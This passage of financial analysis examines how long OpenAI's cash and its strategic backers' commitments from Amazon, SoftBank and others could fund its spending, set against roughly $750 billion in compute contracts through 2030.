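Some of the money in the table would be hard to collect in a slump. Amazon's last $35 billion depends on a listing or a technological milestone, and a lab that ordinary investors refuse to fund is unlikely to manage a listing. If Amazon paid only the $15 billion it promised without conditions, the cloud and chip companies' total would fall to $45 billion, enough for one year at the 2026 burn rate or less than six months if revenue stalled. SoftBank borrowed much of what it invested and might be unable to raise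 another $30 billion.

But if all these backers invested the same amounts every year, their $120 billion would exceed OpenAI's burn even in the bad case. A few very rich investors could then keep the lab going for as long as they wanted, whatever financial investors thought.

OpenAI's contracts limit how far it could cut spending to make the money last. 杨 reports that the company expected its computing agreements to cost about $750 billion through 2030. Spread evenly over five years, that is $150 billion a year, and all the strategic backers' money would cover less than ten months. The actual bills probably start lower and rise later. OpenAI could try to renegotiate, and a supplier that faced losing a customer might accept a delay, which would support the lab without any investment in it.

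For now, OpenAI can rely on its own cash. Since September it has received $10 billion from SoftBank and $11 billion from the new round, and has spent perhaps $15 billion, so it should enter 2027 with about $136 billion. Even if revenue stayed at $50 billion and the company cut no spending, that would last until about mid-2028. If OpenAI met its own forecasts, the cash would last beyond 2029. A company in trouble would start asking for money well before its cash ran out, so Amazon, Nvidia and Abu Dhabi might have to decide during 2027 whether to fund a lab that other investors had given up on.
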